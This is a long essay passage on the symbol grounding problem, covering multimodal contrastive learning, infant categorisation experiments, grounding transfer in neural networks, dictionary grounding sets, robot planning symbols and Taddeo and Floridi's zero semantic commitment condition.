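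Agreement alone is not enough, since two classifiers that put everything in one category agree perfectly. Contrastive learning avoids this by also training the networks to keep sensations from different moments apart. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) works out what this method can recover in theory. The paper assumes that some hidden factors are the same for both senses, that others may differ between them, and that each sense has some factors of its own, such as background noise. Under these assumptions, and given enough data, the networks recover all the information in the factors that are the same for both senses and nothing else.

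However, they recover this information only as a block. If a camera and a hand both register the width and height of boxes, the method can separate these from the boxes' colour, but it may still mix width with height. The proof also assumes that each sense's data fully determine the factors behind them, which is false when the camera sees only one side of a box or the hand touches only one corner. Finally, the method produces continuous quantities, which the robot still has to divide into categories.

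*Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for any number of senses. Its method compares each sense with the average of them all. With six senses, this takes six comparisons instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. A second part of the method tries to reconstruct each sense's data and thereby learns what the average leaves out, so it could keep the difference between a full can and an empty one.

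In the mushroom example, the categories the forager finds depend on which senses it has. Sight and touch both register the width of a cap, so making them agree would again favour the categories small and large. If the ringed mushrooms had a distinctive smell, making sight and smell agree would lead the forager to attend to the ring.

A learner can also decide what belongs together by predicting how its input changes over time. When a robot walks round a chair, the images change a great deal, but each follows smoothly from the last, which is evidence that they show one object. These smooth changes can also reveal depth because, as Harnad notes, the images of nearby things move across the eye faster than those of distant things. But successive views of one chair do not connect it with the chair in the next room. Henry and Kennington's robot, which learned by predicting its camera's view, mostly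 ended up with categories of viewpoints.

Acting on objects can reveal similarities that their appearance doesn't, since two chairs that look different both support a person. Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that a robot could form a concept of an action by clustering many instances of it, together with the conditions before and the effects after. The robot would keep what the successful attempts had in common and drop the accidental details.

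These signals are all unsupervised by the usual test, because nobody supplies correct labels. But Daunhawer and colleagues describe sensations that occur together as "weak supervision", since each serves as an imperfect label for the other. Harnad goes further and counts even sickness after a meal as supervision.

The mushroom example supports his point. Suppose the program records sickness as one more feature, with 1 for sick and 0 for well. The total for grouping by size rises from 250 to 300, while the total for grouping by ring stays at 3,400, so the program still groups the mushrooms by size. Sickness changes the result only if the learner treats it as the thing to predict or gives it far more weight than the other features. Such a learner seems best described as having a goal but no teacher. Methods based on agreement or prediction require less than this, but they give the learner no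 reason to single out poison.

### Categories in infants before and after words

Infants form some categories long before they can name anything. In experiments that Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Susan Rosenkrantz reported in 1993, infants aged three to four months saw photographs of 12 different cats, and then of a new cat next to a dog. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, and they looked longer at the dog, which suggests that they had grouped the cats together and left the dog out. But infants who had first seen 12 dogs did not look longer at a cat.

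In 2004, Robert French, Denis Mareschal and colleagues attributed this difference to the pictures. The dogs varied more than the cats, so most cats fell within the dogs' range, but many dogs fell outside the cats' range. The researchers could remove or reverse the difference by choosing different pictures. This fits Harnad's account well. The infants seem to have grouped animals that looked similar in the pictures, and whether those groups matched the categories "cat" and "dog" depended on which animals the researchers had chosen. A preference measured a few minutes later is also weak evidence that the infants kept the category.

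Words can change the categories infants form. In a 2008 study, Kim Plunkett, Jon-Fan Hu and Leslie Cohen showed ten-month-olds drawings of invented animals that fell into two clusters by features such as leg and neck length. Each infant heard either no names, two names that matched the clusters, two names assigned at random, or the same name for every animal. Afterwards, in silence, the infants saw an animal with the average features of the whole set. This animal should look new to an infant who has formed two categories, because it belongs in neither, but it should look like the most typical member to an infant who has formed one broad category.

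| Names heard | Categories formed |
|---|---|
| None | Two |
| Two, matching the clusters | Two |
| Two, at random | None |
| One for all the animals | One |

The matching names did not change the number of categories, since the infants had found both without help. The single name led them to combine two groups they would otherwise have kept apart, and the random names stopped them from forming groups that were plainly visible. In Harnad's terms, the clusters were far enough apart to be learned from exposure alone, yet names could still change which categories the infants formed. Nobody corrected the infants or asked them to name anything, so a word can change a category without serving as feedback. Words influence the categories in MLDA in much the same way.

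## When do categories become symbols that can be combined?

A category becomes a symbol, in Harnad's sense, when a system can combine its name with other names to express something new. A robot that responds "bottle" to bottles and "red" to red things has only what Harnad called an inert taxonomy. If someone then tells the robot that a "dax" is a red bottle, and it picks out a dax although it has never seen one, it has used the two names as symbols. Cangelosi, in *The Grounding and Sharing of Symbols*, likewise says that internal categories become symbolic when we can combine them into sentences that describe new concepts.

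### Learning words from other words

If a learner can apply a new word to things it knows only from a description, the new word has inherited its grounding from the words in the description. Researchers call this *grounding transfer*. The standard example is Harnad's zebra, which a learner who can already recognize horses and stripes can identify after being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

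Riga, Cangelosi and Greco, in *Symbol Grounding Transfer with Hybrid Self-Organizing/Supervised Neural Networks*, tested it on tiny pictures, five pixels by five. Each showed a square, a cross or a group of four dots, in red, green or blue, at one of nine positions. That makes 81 pictures, of which the networks saw 54 during training. The training had three stages:

1. A self-organising map arranged the pictures by similarity, without any names.
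2. A second network received the map's activity together with the names of the picture's colour and shape. It learned, with correction, to produce those names.
3. The pictures stopped, and the network received only descriptions, such as "square & green = SOD".

The researchers then showed the networks the other 27 pictures, including green squares, for the first time. All 30 networks had learned the colour and shape names perfectly, and they gave the right object name for 89.7 per cent of the new pictures. The new pictures showed only three kinds of object, so even guessing among those three names would have scored 33 per cent.

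Transfer works here because the word "green" and the sight of something green come to activate the same parts of the network. In the third stage, the words "green" and "square" activate their respective parts, and the network links those parts to "SOD". A picture of a green square later activates the same parts through the map, so the network produces "SOD".

This does not seem to depend on the clustering in the first stage. Riga and colleagues report that earlier networks, which learned everything with correction, did about as well. In one of those earlier studies, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad found that networks could learn a higher-order category such as "symmetric" either directly from the input or from descriptions using names they had already learned.

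### Toil and theft

Harnad calls learning a category by trial and error *sensorimotor toil*, and learning it from a description *symbolic theft*. The theft is harmless because someone who tells you that toadstools are white with red spots still knows it afterwards. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad simulated a competition between the two strategies to see which would win.

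The simulated foragers lived on a grid of 400 squares with 40 mushrooms. They had to eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with a dark stalk. If a mushroom had both features, they had to eat it, mark its location and return there later. Three other features were irrelevant. Each forager was a small neural network, and the best 20 in every generation of 100 produced the next generation.

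All the foragers learned by toil to eat, to mark, and to make a matching call for each action. From the 200th generation on, they also had to learn when to return. "Toilers" learned this from the mushrooms' features. "Thieves" did not receive the features, so they had to learn from other foragers' calls that EAT and MARK together meant "return".

Over ten runs, the best thieves returned correctly to 54.7 mushrooms on average and the best toilers to 44.1. When the population started as half thieves and half toilers, the thieves took over completely in fewer than ten generations.

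The thieves' advantage is less surprising given how they learned. They too received correction after every attempt, so they learned the category by trial and error rather than from a single statement. Their signal was cleaner because the calls left out the three irrelevant features. The speakers also lost nothing by calling, since each forager was alone in its world when it collected mushrooms.

The score also doesn't establish that a thief could recognise the right mushrooms by sight without hearing a call. Riga and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of grounding transfer because it ended with a test on pictures. The mushroom simulation supports the more modest conclusion that once some foragers can sort mushrooms reliably, others can learn more easily from their calls than from the mushrooms themselves.

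### How many words need direct grounding?

If a learner can pick up so many meanings from descriptions, it may need to connect only a few words to the world directly. In the dictionary studies, about 1 per cent of the words were enough in principle to break every circle of definitions.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call a word *definable* from a set of known words if every word in its definition is either in the set or definable from it. A *grounding set* is a set from which every word in the dictionary is definable.

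For example, suppose a dictionary defines "fair" by "just", "just" by "fair" and "right", and "right" by "just". A reader who knows only "just" can learn the other two words from their definitions, but a reader who knows only "fair" can't, because "just" and "right" still depend on each other.

In a real dictionary, there are far too many circles to list, and no known method finds the smallest grounding set quickly for every network. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues gave the problem to an optimisation program and added circles to its list of constraints as they were needed. They found these sizes, counting only the first meaning of each word:

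| Dictionary | Words | Words in the kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | About 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | About 1,396 |

The last two are approximate because, after several days of computing, the program had found sets that were only close to the smallest possible.

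The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with a limited English vocabulary. Their editors meant to define everything using about 2,000 common words, but did not quite keep to this. In principle, fewer than a quarter as many would have been enough.

Between 51 and 84 per cent of the words in the smallest sets come from what Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the core, a large block of words that all lead to one another through their definitions. People learn core words early and use them often, but on average these words are no more concrete than the words outside the kernel. A learner who started from one of these sets would therefore have to learn some fairly abstract words from experience, not only words like "horse", which a child can learn when someone points. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues don't think anyone learns a language this neatly, and they expect people to go on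 mixing experience with definitions throughout their lives.

The counts also leave out the means of combining words, including function words such as "if" and "is". "Not" is normally classed as a function word too, so if a dictionary defined "bad" as "not good", the program would record only that "bad" depends on "good". A learner who knew the 373 words but had no grammar could not use the definitions.

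### Symbols for planning

Robots that plan need symbols with explicit rules for combining them. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out which symbols such a robot needs, given what it can do.

They start with a robot that already has some skills, such as opening a door or picking up a bottle. Each skill works from some situations and leads to others, where a situation includes everything the robot senses about itself and its surroundings. A symbol is a name for a test that the robot can run on its situation, and for the set of all situations that pass. The logical words then have exact meanings:

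- "A and B" names the situations that are in both sets.
- "A or B" names the situations that are in at least one of them.
- "Not A" names all the situations outside A.

To check a plan with two skills, the robot first checks that the first skill works from every situation it might be in now. It then works out every situation that skill might leave it in, and checks that the second skill works from all of them. Suppose a robot puts down a block and may miss the centre of its target by up to 2 centimetres. If its next skill tolerates an error of 3 centimetres, the plan is safe. If the skill tolerates only 1.5 centimetres, the plan may work but isn't guaranteed to.

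Konidaris and colleagues proved that a robot can check any plan in this way if and only if it can represent where each skill works and calculate where each skill leads. The robot's skills therefore determine which symbols it needs. A robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock needs only four symbols, however detailed its camera images are: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it is holding the key, and whether the lock is open.

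They also built a robot that learned its own symbols from 3D scans, its position on a map and its joint angles. One of these symbols amounted to "the cupboard door is open", which the robot needed to judge whether it could pick up the bottle inside. The robot did not form this category by grouping cupboards that looked alike.

So a robot with more skills needs more symbols. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) proposed a loop in which a robot learns symbols from its skills, uses them to find higher-level skills, and then learns more abstract symbols from those skills.

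### A worked example: "stackable"

In *Bottom-Up Learning of Object Categories, Action Effects and Logical Rules*, Ugur and Piater (2015) had a robot develop planning symbols in two stages. The robot first acted on single objects, grouped the effects, and learned to predict from an object's appearance which effect an action would have. It needed these predictions because an effect it cannot predict is no use in a plan. The robot then experimented with pairs of objects and used what it learned to plan towers.

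To see how this can produce a symbol, suppose a robot has a cup 8 centimetres wide, a large block 10 centimetres wide and a small block 5 centimetres wide. It releases one object above another and records what happens:

| Object released | Object below | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small block | Cup | Drops in |
| Large block | Cup | Stays on top |
| Small block | Large block | Stays on top |

The robot learns to predict these effects from the objects' shapes and widths. It can then use "stackable(x, y)" as the name of a test: does it predict that x will stay on top of y? The test applies to a pair of objects, since the small block is stackable on the large block but not on the cup. The robot can also store a rule:

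**Stack x on y**

- Needs: the robot is holding x, nothing is on y, and stackable(x, y).
- Result: x is on y, and the robot is no longer holding x.

If someone now asks for a tower of all three objects, the robot can work out, without having seen such a tower, that the large block should go on the cup and the small block on the large one. It can rule out starting with the small block on the cup because that pair fails the test. A program that grouped objects by appearance would probably have put the two blocks in one category, which could not explain why only one of them falls into the cup.

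The system in *DeepSym* (2020) learned a similar distinction between cups of different sizes, but only when stacking became one of the robot's actions, as Konidaris's argument predicts. An object released above a larger cup fell in, while an object larger than the cup rested on its walls.

"Stackable" seems closer to Harnad's idea of a symbol than the names in most clustering experiments. It is an arbitrary token that rules can combine with others to form new statements, and a test connects it to the world. If we connected it to the wrong test, the robot's towers would fall.

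### What robots lose by using symbols

A symbol leaves out detail. A block 1 centimetre off centre and a block 3 centimetres off centre may both count as "on the cup", but the next block placed on top may stay up in only one case. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing detail matters.

Researchers trained a neural network on 160,000 simulated moves in which a robot arm picked up blocks and put them down at random. The network had to predict where the blocks would end up, but part of it could pass on only yes-or-no values. These values became the robot's symbols, some describing single blocks and others relations between two blocks.

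The robot then had to recreate arrangements of two to four blocks, with every block within 5 centimetres of its target. One planner assumed that each action would have its most common effect. A second planner also considered less common effects:

| Moves used to make the arrangement | Most common effect only | Less common effects too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 28.9% |

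Both planners did much worse on longer problems. When the network could pass on intermediate values instead of only yes or no, its average prediction error fell from 3.34 to 2.01 centimetres.

Dogangun and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of prediction. Their robot makes a plan with symbols, then uses the more precise network to predict where the blocks will end up. If no plan passes this check, the robot searches for a new one without symbols. It succeeded on 82 per cent of the two-move problems and 60 per cent of the five-move problems. These figures rose to 91 and 72 per cent when it could look at the blocks after each move and plan again.

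The symbols were still useful. They solved about 60 per cent of the problems, in an average of 0.006 seconds each, compared with 0.93 seconds for the search without symbols. But these were the easier problems. The result suggests that a robot can reason quickly with its categories as long as the detail they discard doesn't affect the outcome.

In these experiments, the robot could already pick up and place blocks. In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026) had a robot start from random movements and find categories of actions and objects together. Their network predicts the object's position and the forces on the hand throughout each movement, so it can distinguish pushing a block to a place from lifting it there, even though the block ends up in the same spot.

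When this robot encounters a new object, it tries a few actions and chooses the category whose predicted effects best match what happens. On tasks that involved moving and stacking objects, Kilic and colleagues found that this led to more precise plans than choosing the category by appearance. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a method that also learns symbols and skills together, but from demonstrations rather than from the robot's own exploration.

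### Perceptual symbol systems

In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a rival account of how we combine concepts, which he called *perceptual symbol systems*. As Cangelosi describes it, we re-enact, or simulate, the experiences behind each basic symbol and merge the results. To understand that a zebra is a horse with stripes, we would imagine a horse and add stripes to it.

Imagining the combination has an advantage over Harnad's "horse & stripes", which also fits a horse under a striped blanket. Someone who imagines a zebra has to put the stripes somewhere, and putting them on the horse's coat rules out the blanket. But we still need grammar to work out from the words where the stripes go. It is also unclear how an imagined horse, which presumably has a particular posture, could mean *any* horse.

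The existing models do not show which account is right. Cangelosi considers one of his robot models an implementation of Barsalou's theory. That model learns new action words from combinations of old ones. We could describe Riga and colleagues' networks in the same way, since the names "green" and "square" reactivate parts of the network that respond to pictures. But these names are also arbitrary tokens, as Harnad's account requires.

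Konidaris's robot fits Barsalou's theory less well because, in the simplest version of the method, it can plan without its sensory tests once it has worked out which skills can follow which. Dogangun and colleagues' robot falls in between, because it plans with symbols and then predicts the blocks' positions step by step, which resembles a simulation. This worked better than planning with symbols alone, so a robot may benefit from both methods, though that is not evidence that people use both.

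### "Not" and "justice"

Negation is a hard case for any theory that starts from the senses, because nothing we see or touch corresponds to "not". Riga and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can join names only with an implicit "and", so the networks could not learn from a description that a dax is red but *not* square.

Planning symbols handle negation better. "Not open" names every situation that fails the test for "open", so the robot needs no separate experience of "not". But many planning systems list the statements that are true and treat all others as false. A robot using such a list cannot tell "these blocks are not stackable" from "nobody has checked whether these blocks are stackable".

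Imagining a scene isn't enough to distinguish "the ball is on the table" from "the ball is not on the table", because we would imagine the ball on the table for both. A simulation theory could explain the second sentence by having us notice that the scene in front of us differs from the imagined one, but something else still has to mark the difference between the two sentences. An arbitrary symbol with a rule for its use would do this well.

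Harnad argued that we can learn abstract words such as "justice" through descriptions, but the dictionary studies show where this could fail. In the earlier example, "fair", "just" and "right" were defined in terms of one another, so no number of concrete words would let a learner work out all three from their definitions. They have to learn at least one of them another way.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues would reply that we can learn some abstract words from examples. They discuss *Schadenfreude*, which means glee at another person's misfortune. A child can learn "glee" when someone points out people who look and act gleeful, and "misfortune" from cases of good and bad luck. Similarly, a child might learn "unfair" when a sister gets a bigger slice of cake or a teacher punishes the wrong pupil.

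Feelings may also give abstract words some basis in experience. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues cite experiments by Kousta and others in which people recognised certain abstract words faster than concrete ones because of their emotional associations. But the task was to tell real words from made-up ones, so it didn't measure how well people understood them.

The hardest question is what would correct the learner's mistakes. Suppose a robot hands out sweets to two children and tries to avoid complaints. It may discover that equal shares work and form a useful symbol for them. But if the children are too frightened to complain, unequal shares will work just as well, so the robot will have learned how to avoid complaints rather than what is just. We could give it more effects to predict, but we would have to decide which ones matter to justice.

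Harnad could reply that more examples and descriptions would improve the robot's category. This seems right about how learning "justice" could begin. But a forager who mistakes a toadstool for food is corrected by getting sick, whatever anyone believes about toadstools, whereas correction about justice comes from other people, who often disagree. Two people can understand the word equally well and still disagree about whether a tax is just, so Harnad's test of picking out the right things has no agreed set of right answers for such words.

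## Does the meaning come from the robot or from its designers?

Designers choose a robot's sensors, the features its program computes and often the number of categories it will form. If those choices already contain the meanings the robot should find for itself, its symbols have only borrowed meaning, like the words in a book. Taddeo and Floridi argue in their 2005 philosophical review, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, that this happened in all eight attempts they examined. They are right that designers contribute a great deal, but their standard is so strict that a human infant would not meet it.

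### The Z condition

They call this rule the *zero semantic commitment condition*, or Z condition. It has three parts:

- **No innate meanings.** The designer may not install anything in the agent that already has meaning.
- **No imported meanings.** Nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside.
- **Other resources are allowed.** The agent may have sensors, motors, algorithms and abilities to learn, as long as none of these is already semantic.

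The first two parts are there because an explanation of where meaning comes from cannot start with meaning. Kismet, a robotic head built at MIT, could see, hear and make facial expressions. To teach it a word, a trainer would show it a green object and say "green", then hide the object and bring it back only when Kismet made a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi object that the trainer has supplied the link between the word and the object, so the lesson differs little from uploading a table of words and their meanings. They accept that such methods can work in practice, but they are asking how an agent could ground its symbols by itself, from scratch.

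The ban on innate meanings goes further than Harnad's original problem. Harnad wanted the meaning of symbols to be intrinsic to the system, but he allowed some of its feature detectors to be innate. He later suggested that people's detectors for stripes might be largely inborn, while those for horses have to be learned.

Taddeo and Floridi never define "semantic resource". A dictionary clearly is one and a camera clearly is not, but most of what a designer puts into a clustering robot falls between the two.

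### The case against unsupervised learning

To test Harnad's proposal, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called PERC, which has a digital camera and a neural network but no meanings. They ask how it could arrive at a category such as "quadruped animal", and argue as follows:

1. If PERC learns from correct answers, people have selected the examples and supplied the answers, so the category comes from them.
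2. If PERC learns without correct answers, its network still needs built-in biases and feature detectors to reach the desired output. A designer has to put these in.
3. After training, someone has to check whether the groups make sense. That person is outside the system.
4. So in both cases any grounding comes from outside.

They also consider letting PERC use one horse to stand for all horses. If that horse is white, PERC needs some basis for treating the horse's four legs as important and its colour as irrelevant.

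The second step is correct about biases. The theorems on clustering in an earlier section show that no learner can do without them. But for the same reason, a rule that treated every bias as a meaning would exclude every possible learner, so we have to look at what each bias contributes. The robot that Araki and colleagues taught about 50 household objects is a good test, because the researchers explained how they made their choices:

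| Choice | How the researchers made it | Did it bring in people's categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | They used a camera, pressure sensors and a microphone | No, though it limited what the robot could find |
| Touch features | They kept two numbers related to hardness | Partly, since they expected hardness to matter |
| Number of categories | They used the number of groups on which nine volunteers agreed most | Yes |
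| Choice among clusterings | They kept those that best predicted the volunteers' words | Yes |
| Final score | They compared the result with the volunteers' sorting | No, because the robot had already learned |

Taddeo and Floridi's suspicion is largely justified for this robot, because two of the choices used information about the categories the researchers hoped to see. But neither choice is essential to unsupervised learning. Later programs estimated the number of categories from the data, and a robot could choose among clusterings without consulting anyone's words.

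The third step of the argument is mistaken, because the robot can have groups without anyone comparing them with ours. The comparison is needed only to find out whether they match. If the volunteers had gone home before the scoring, the robot would still have predicted that a new plastic bottle would feel hard. It would be different if the researchers had used the score to adjust the program. Taniguchi and colleagues did something similar with their humanoid robot, choosing constants by trial and error to make its categories resemble people's.

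A robot can also do some checking itself. *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot* (Cohen and Beal, 1999) describes a robot that plans to move towards an object by turning its left wheel one way and its right wheel the other. When it carries out the plan, it spins on the spot. Nobody has to tell the robot that the plan was bad, because the object is no closer.

Cohen and Beal contrast this with an expert system that receives "stiff neck" and "headache" and prints "meningitis". These words are meaningful to the doctors who type them in and read the answer, but not to the program, so only a person could notice if it printed nonsense. People can easily assume that the program understands the words because they themselves do.

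### Can we reinterpret a network's inputs?

The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had raised a related objection in *Symbol Grounding* (1993), which argues that the internal states of neural networks are no better grounded than the symbols in an ordinary program. Networks of the time rarely received raw sensory data. Programmers first described the world in numbers, and the network learned from those numbers.

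Suppose a programmer gives a network the length, weight and number of legs of various animals, and it learns to separate birds from mammals. Someone else could read the same numbers as the length, price and number of doors of various vehicles. The network would run exactly as before. Its states depend on the numbers it receives, but only the programmer connects those numbers with animals.

Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, agrees with this criticism of such networks, because they relate one set of symbols to another and so ground nothing. But he denies that the criticism applies to a system whose input comes from real objects through its own sensors. If a robot could deal with the world as fully as a person can, it would go on picking out cats when it produced the symbol CAT, even if everyone else interpreted the symbol differently.

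Christiansen and Chater's second objection concerns mistakes. At night, people sometimes mistake shadows for a person. But if a concept means whatever regularly triggers it, a concept triggered by people and some shadows means "person or person-like shadow", so applying it to a shadow is not a mistake.

Training alone can't fix the meaning if the examples included no misleading shadows, because they then fit "person" and "person or shadow" equally well. Only the learner's later responses, including the supposed mistakes, show which concept it acquired. Counting only responses in good conditions, such as daylight, doesn't solve the problem either, because we have to know the concept before we can say which conditions are good. Daylight is better for detecting people, but night is better for detecting people or shadows.

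Harnad replies with his mushroom forager, which is wrong whenever it eats a mushroom that makes it sick or leaves one that would have fed it, whatever the mushrooms "really" are. This seems to me the right kind of answer, and it also explains why taking a shadow for a person is a mistake. Someone who does so expects the shadow to move aside or say hello, and it does neither. A system that only produces labels has no such expectations, so Christiansen and Chater's objection still applies to it.

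Christiansen and Chater also ask how a symbol could correlate with something that doesn't exist. Harnad answers that we define such things in terms of things that do exist, as with his Peekaboo Unicorn. Christiansen and Chater think this would lead to the absurd conclusion that we could learn what exists by studying language, because any word without a definition would have to name something real. But when Harnad's learner acquires a word without a definition, it links the word to samples it has met. Those encounters show that the samples exist, and the lack of a definition is no further evidence of this.

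### Is grounding an empirical matter?

Harnad's more general reply is that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that nobody can prove it either necessary or sufficient for meaning. He wants to find a mechanism that can sort and name things as people do, and experiments can test whether a given mechanism does this. He is only betting that a robot with all our abilities would also mean what it says.

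Christiansen and Chater answer that anyone could avoid any philosophical problem in this way. A scientist could claim to be interested only in a science of what is good, not in the philosophy of ethics, but would soon run into the same difficulties. Taddeo and Floridi argue that Harnad's proposal is too general to be of much interest unless it is about meaning, in which case the objection applies in full.

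I think the dilemma conflates independence from interpreters with independence from designers. Whether a robot can pick out cats without anyone interpreting its output is a question with a definite answer, and the programs that prompted the grounding problem could not do it. But Harnad's test does not cover where the robot's categories came from. A vending machine would still sort coins correctly if everyone forgot what money was, but its engineers decided which coins it should tell apart and how. Similarly, a symbol's link to a thing can hold without interpreters even if designers made that link. Harnad is mainly concerned with independence from interpreters, while Taddeo and Floridi also require independence from designers.

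### A robot that predicted its own sensors

In the late 1990s, Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen tried to reduce the designers' part. Their paper *Continuous Categories For a Mobile Robot* (1999) describes a small wheeled robot with a gripper, distance sensors, a bump sensor and a simple camera. The robot turned by a random amount, drove to the object most directly ahead, stopped shortly after touching it and backed away. It repeated this until it had encountered each of six objects at least five times: a wall, a bucket, a desk leg, a ball and two cups of different sizes.

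Each object had the same red mark, and the camera only looked for red patches. The robot therefore couldn't tell the objects apart by looking. It had to use what happened when it touched them, in these steps:

1. **Find an event.** The program compares recent readings with four simple patterns, such as a sudden jump. When one matches well enough, it saves five seconds of readings around that moment, at ten readings a second.
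2. **Compare each sensor's readings.** It treats a series of readings as a list of numbers and measures the distance between two lists x and y as √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².
3. **Describe the readings by typical patterns.** For each sensor, the program learns one or two typical patterns and records how similar the new series is to each, where similarity is 1 divided by distance. If the distances to two patterns are 1 and 4, the similarities are 1 and 0.25, so the series counts as 80 per cent like the first pattern and 20 per cent like the second.
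4. **Group the events.** It groups events with similar descriptions, giving weight at first only to sensors that changed suddenly.
5. **Average each group.** The average series, called a prototype, represents the category.

The third step can detect differences such as the one between the ball and the small cup. Both briefly broke an infrared beam at the front of the gripper, but when the robot stopped, the ball rolled away and broke the beam again. The ball's readings were 26.6 per cent like the second pattern, compared with 17.1 per cent for the small cup.

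Events with the same object mostly ended up close together. In one of the analyses, the ball, the cups and the desk leg formed a higher-level group of things that fit in the gripper, separate from the wall. The robot had no words for these groups and stored them under arbitrary symbols.

Rosenstein and Cohen take the meaning of such a symbol to be what it lets the robot predict. When the latest readings match the start of the prototype for hitting a wall, the robot can predict that its bump sensor is about to go off. This is a modest kind of meaning. Cohen and Beal, from the same laboratory, say the robot knows how its sensors react when it drives into a wall but has no concept of a wall. It doesn't represent the event as one thing doing something to another.

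The designers also chose the four event patterns, the five-second window, the distance formula, the number of typical patterns and the red marks. But none of these choices specified that balls differ from cups, and the robot found that difference because balls roll.

### Is a coordinate system a semantic resource?

Taddeo and Floridi consider an earlier version of this method, which Rosenstein and Cohen (1998) also used in *Concepts from Time Series* to form categories that help an agent predict. In that version, simulated agents chased or avoided one another while the program recorded the distance between them. Similar records formed groups that people could call "chase", "contact" or "escape".

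To explain their objection, Taddeo and Floridi describe a robot that is 2,000 millimetres from an object at one moment and 2,015 at the next. If we plot distance against time, we can see that the robot is moving away. They argue that the coordinate system and the conventions for plotting on it are a semantic framework. The robot did not develop this framework, so the programmer must have supplied it, and the method fails the Z condition.

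This objection seems mistaken. We need to know what the axes stand for to read the graph, but the program applies the distance formula to a stored list of numbers without using the graph. If we relabelled the axes "temperature" and "day of the week", the program would form the same groups. The coordinates have no meaning for the robot, so they seem to be the kind of computational resource that the third part of the Z condition allows.

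They still affect what the robot can find. Suppose it records its distance from an object three times in each of three encounters:

| Encounter | Distances (mm) | Changes (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| A, approaching | 2,000, 1,900, 1,800 | −100, −100 |
| B, approaching from further away | 2,600, 2,500, 2,400 | −100, −100 |
| C, moving away | 2,000, 2,100, 2,200 | +100, +100 |

If the program compares the distances, A is 447 from C and 1,039 from B, so it groups A, an approach, with C, a retreat. If it compares the changes, A is 0 from B and 283 from C, so it groups A with B, the other approach. The designer's choice of coordinates determines whether the robot forms a category of approaching things.

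Cohen and Beal recount a similar case. A program called AM discovered many concepts in number theory, but the same approach worked less well in other fields. Doug Lenat, who created AM, and John Seely Brown concluded that it had worked because expressions in its programming language, LISP, resemble mathematical ones. Changing such an expression at random often produces other sensible mathematics.

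So a way of representing data can strongly affect which categories a robot learns without containing any meaning itself. The designer's knowledge enters when someone picks the representation *because* it gives the categories people want. A designer who represented every sensor's data as changes, because changes tend to matter, would import much less knowledge than one who tried different representations until "approach" appeared. The Z condition doesn't allow for this difference of degree.

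### Meaning from the robot's own actions

Two years after their review, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi proposed a method called *action-based semantics* that they thought did meet the condition. In this method, an agent's first meanings are internal states that its own actions cause, so nobody has to supply them.

Their example is an imaginary robot called FOTOC, which moves around a laboratory. It consists of two machines, one that acts and one that attaches symbols:

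1. FOTOC turns left by 30 degrees, which puts the first machine into a certain internal state. A turn of 15 degrees would put it into the same state if the machine cannot register the difference.
2. The first machine passes this state to the second, which registers even less detail. The second machine may treat left and right turns alike.
3. The second machine searches its memory for a state that it cannot distinguish from this one. If there is none, it takes an unused symbol, say "Q7", and stores it with the state. If there is one, it uses the symbol it stored before.

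"Q7" then stands for turning. We can write the symbol as g(f(e)), where e is the robot's interaction with its surroundings, f maps that interaction to the first machine's state, and g maps the state to the second machine's symbol. The symbol is arbitrary. FOTOC needs no goal, because even an accidental turn produces the state that gives the symbol its meaning.

The robot also has to use each symbol consistently. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that early agents could learn this by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the pairings they use most. They appeal to simulated evolution to explain why agents would learn this way. Agents live in different parts of an environment, and some parts give more energy to agents that keep their pairings stable. Later generations exchange symbols, and agents that hide when another agent's symbol signals a predator are more likely to survive. Taddeo and Floridi offer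 this as one possible route and report no experiment.

The solution uses resources much like those they had rejected. FOTOC's hardware treats turns of 15 and 30 degrees as the same, just as Rosenstein and Cohen's formula treats similar lists of readings as the same. If the formula is a semantic framework, the hardware seems to be one too.

Using evolution raises the same difficulty. In their 2005 review, Taddeo and Floridi discussed Ron Sun's proposal that agents might acquire their first goals through simulated evolution. They objected that the programmer chooses the environment and decides which agents succeed. They say that no central rule selects the agents in their own scenario, because each agent depends on the energy available where it lives. But someone still has to decide which behaviour gets the energy. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that nature would do this for real organisms,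 but Sun could say the same.

### Can anything meet the condition?

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka also concludes that action-based semantics fails the Z condition, although she considers it one of the best-developed attempts to solve the grounding problem. In her view, the relation between FOTOC's symbols and its internal states is far too loose, and the theory's notion of action is defective. Her most serious criticism is that the symbols cannot misrepresent anything.

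Suppose FOTOC's wheels slip on a wet floor. Its motors run as they do for a left turn and the first machine enters its usual state, but the robot goes straight on. The second machine produces "Q7". If "Q7" means the internal state, it is correct wherever the robot goes, because the machine is in that state. The robot can therefore never discover that it has used "Q7" wrongly, and Bielecka asks what use the symbol is to it. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue more generally that an agent must be able to misrepresent things to learn from its mistakes.

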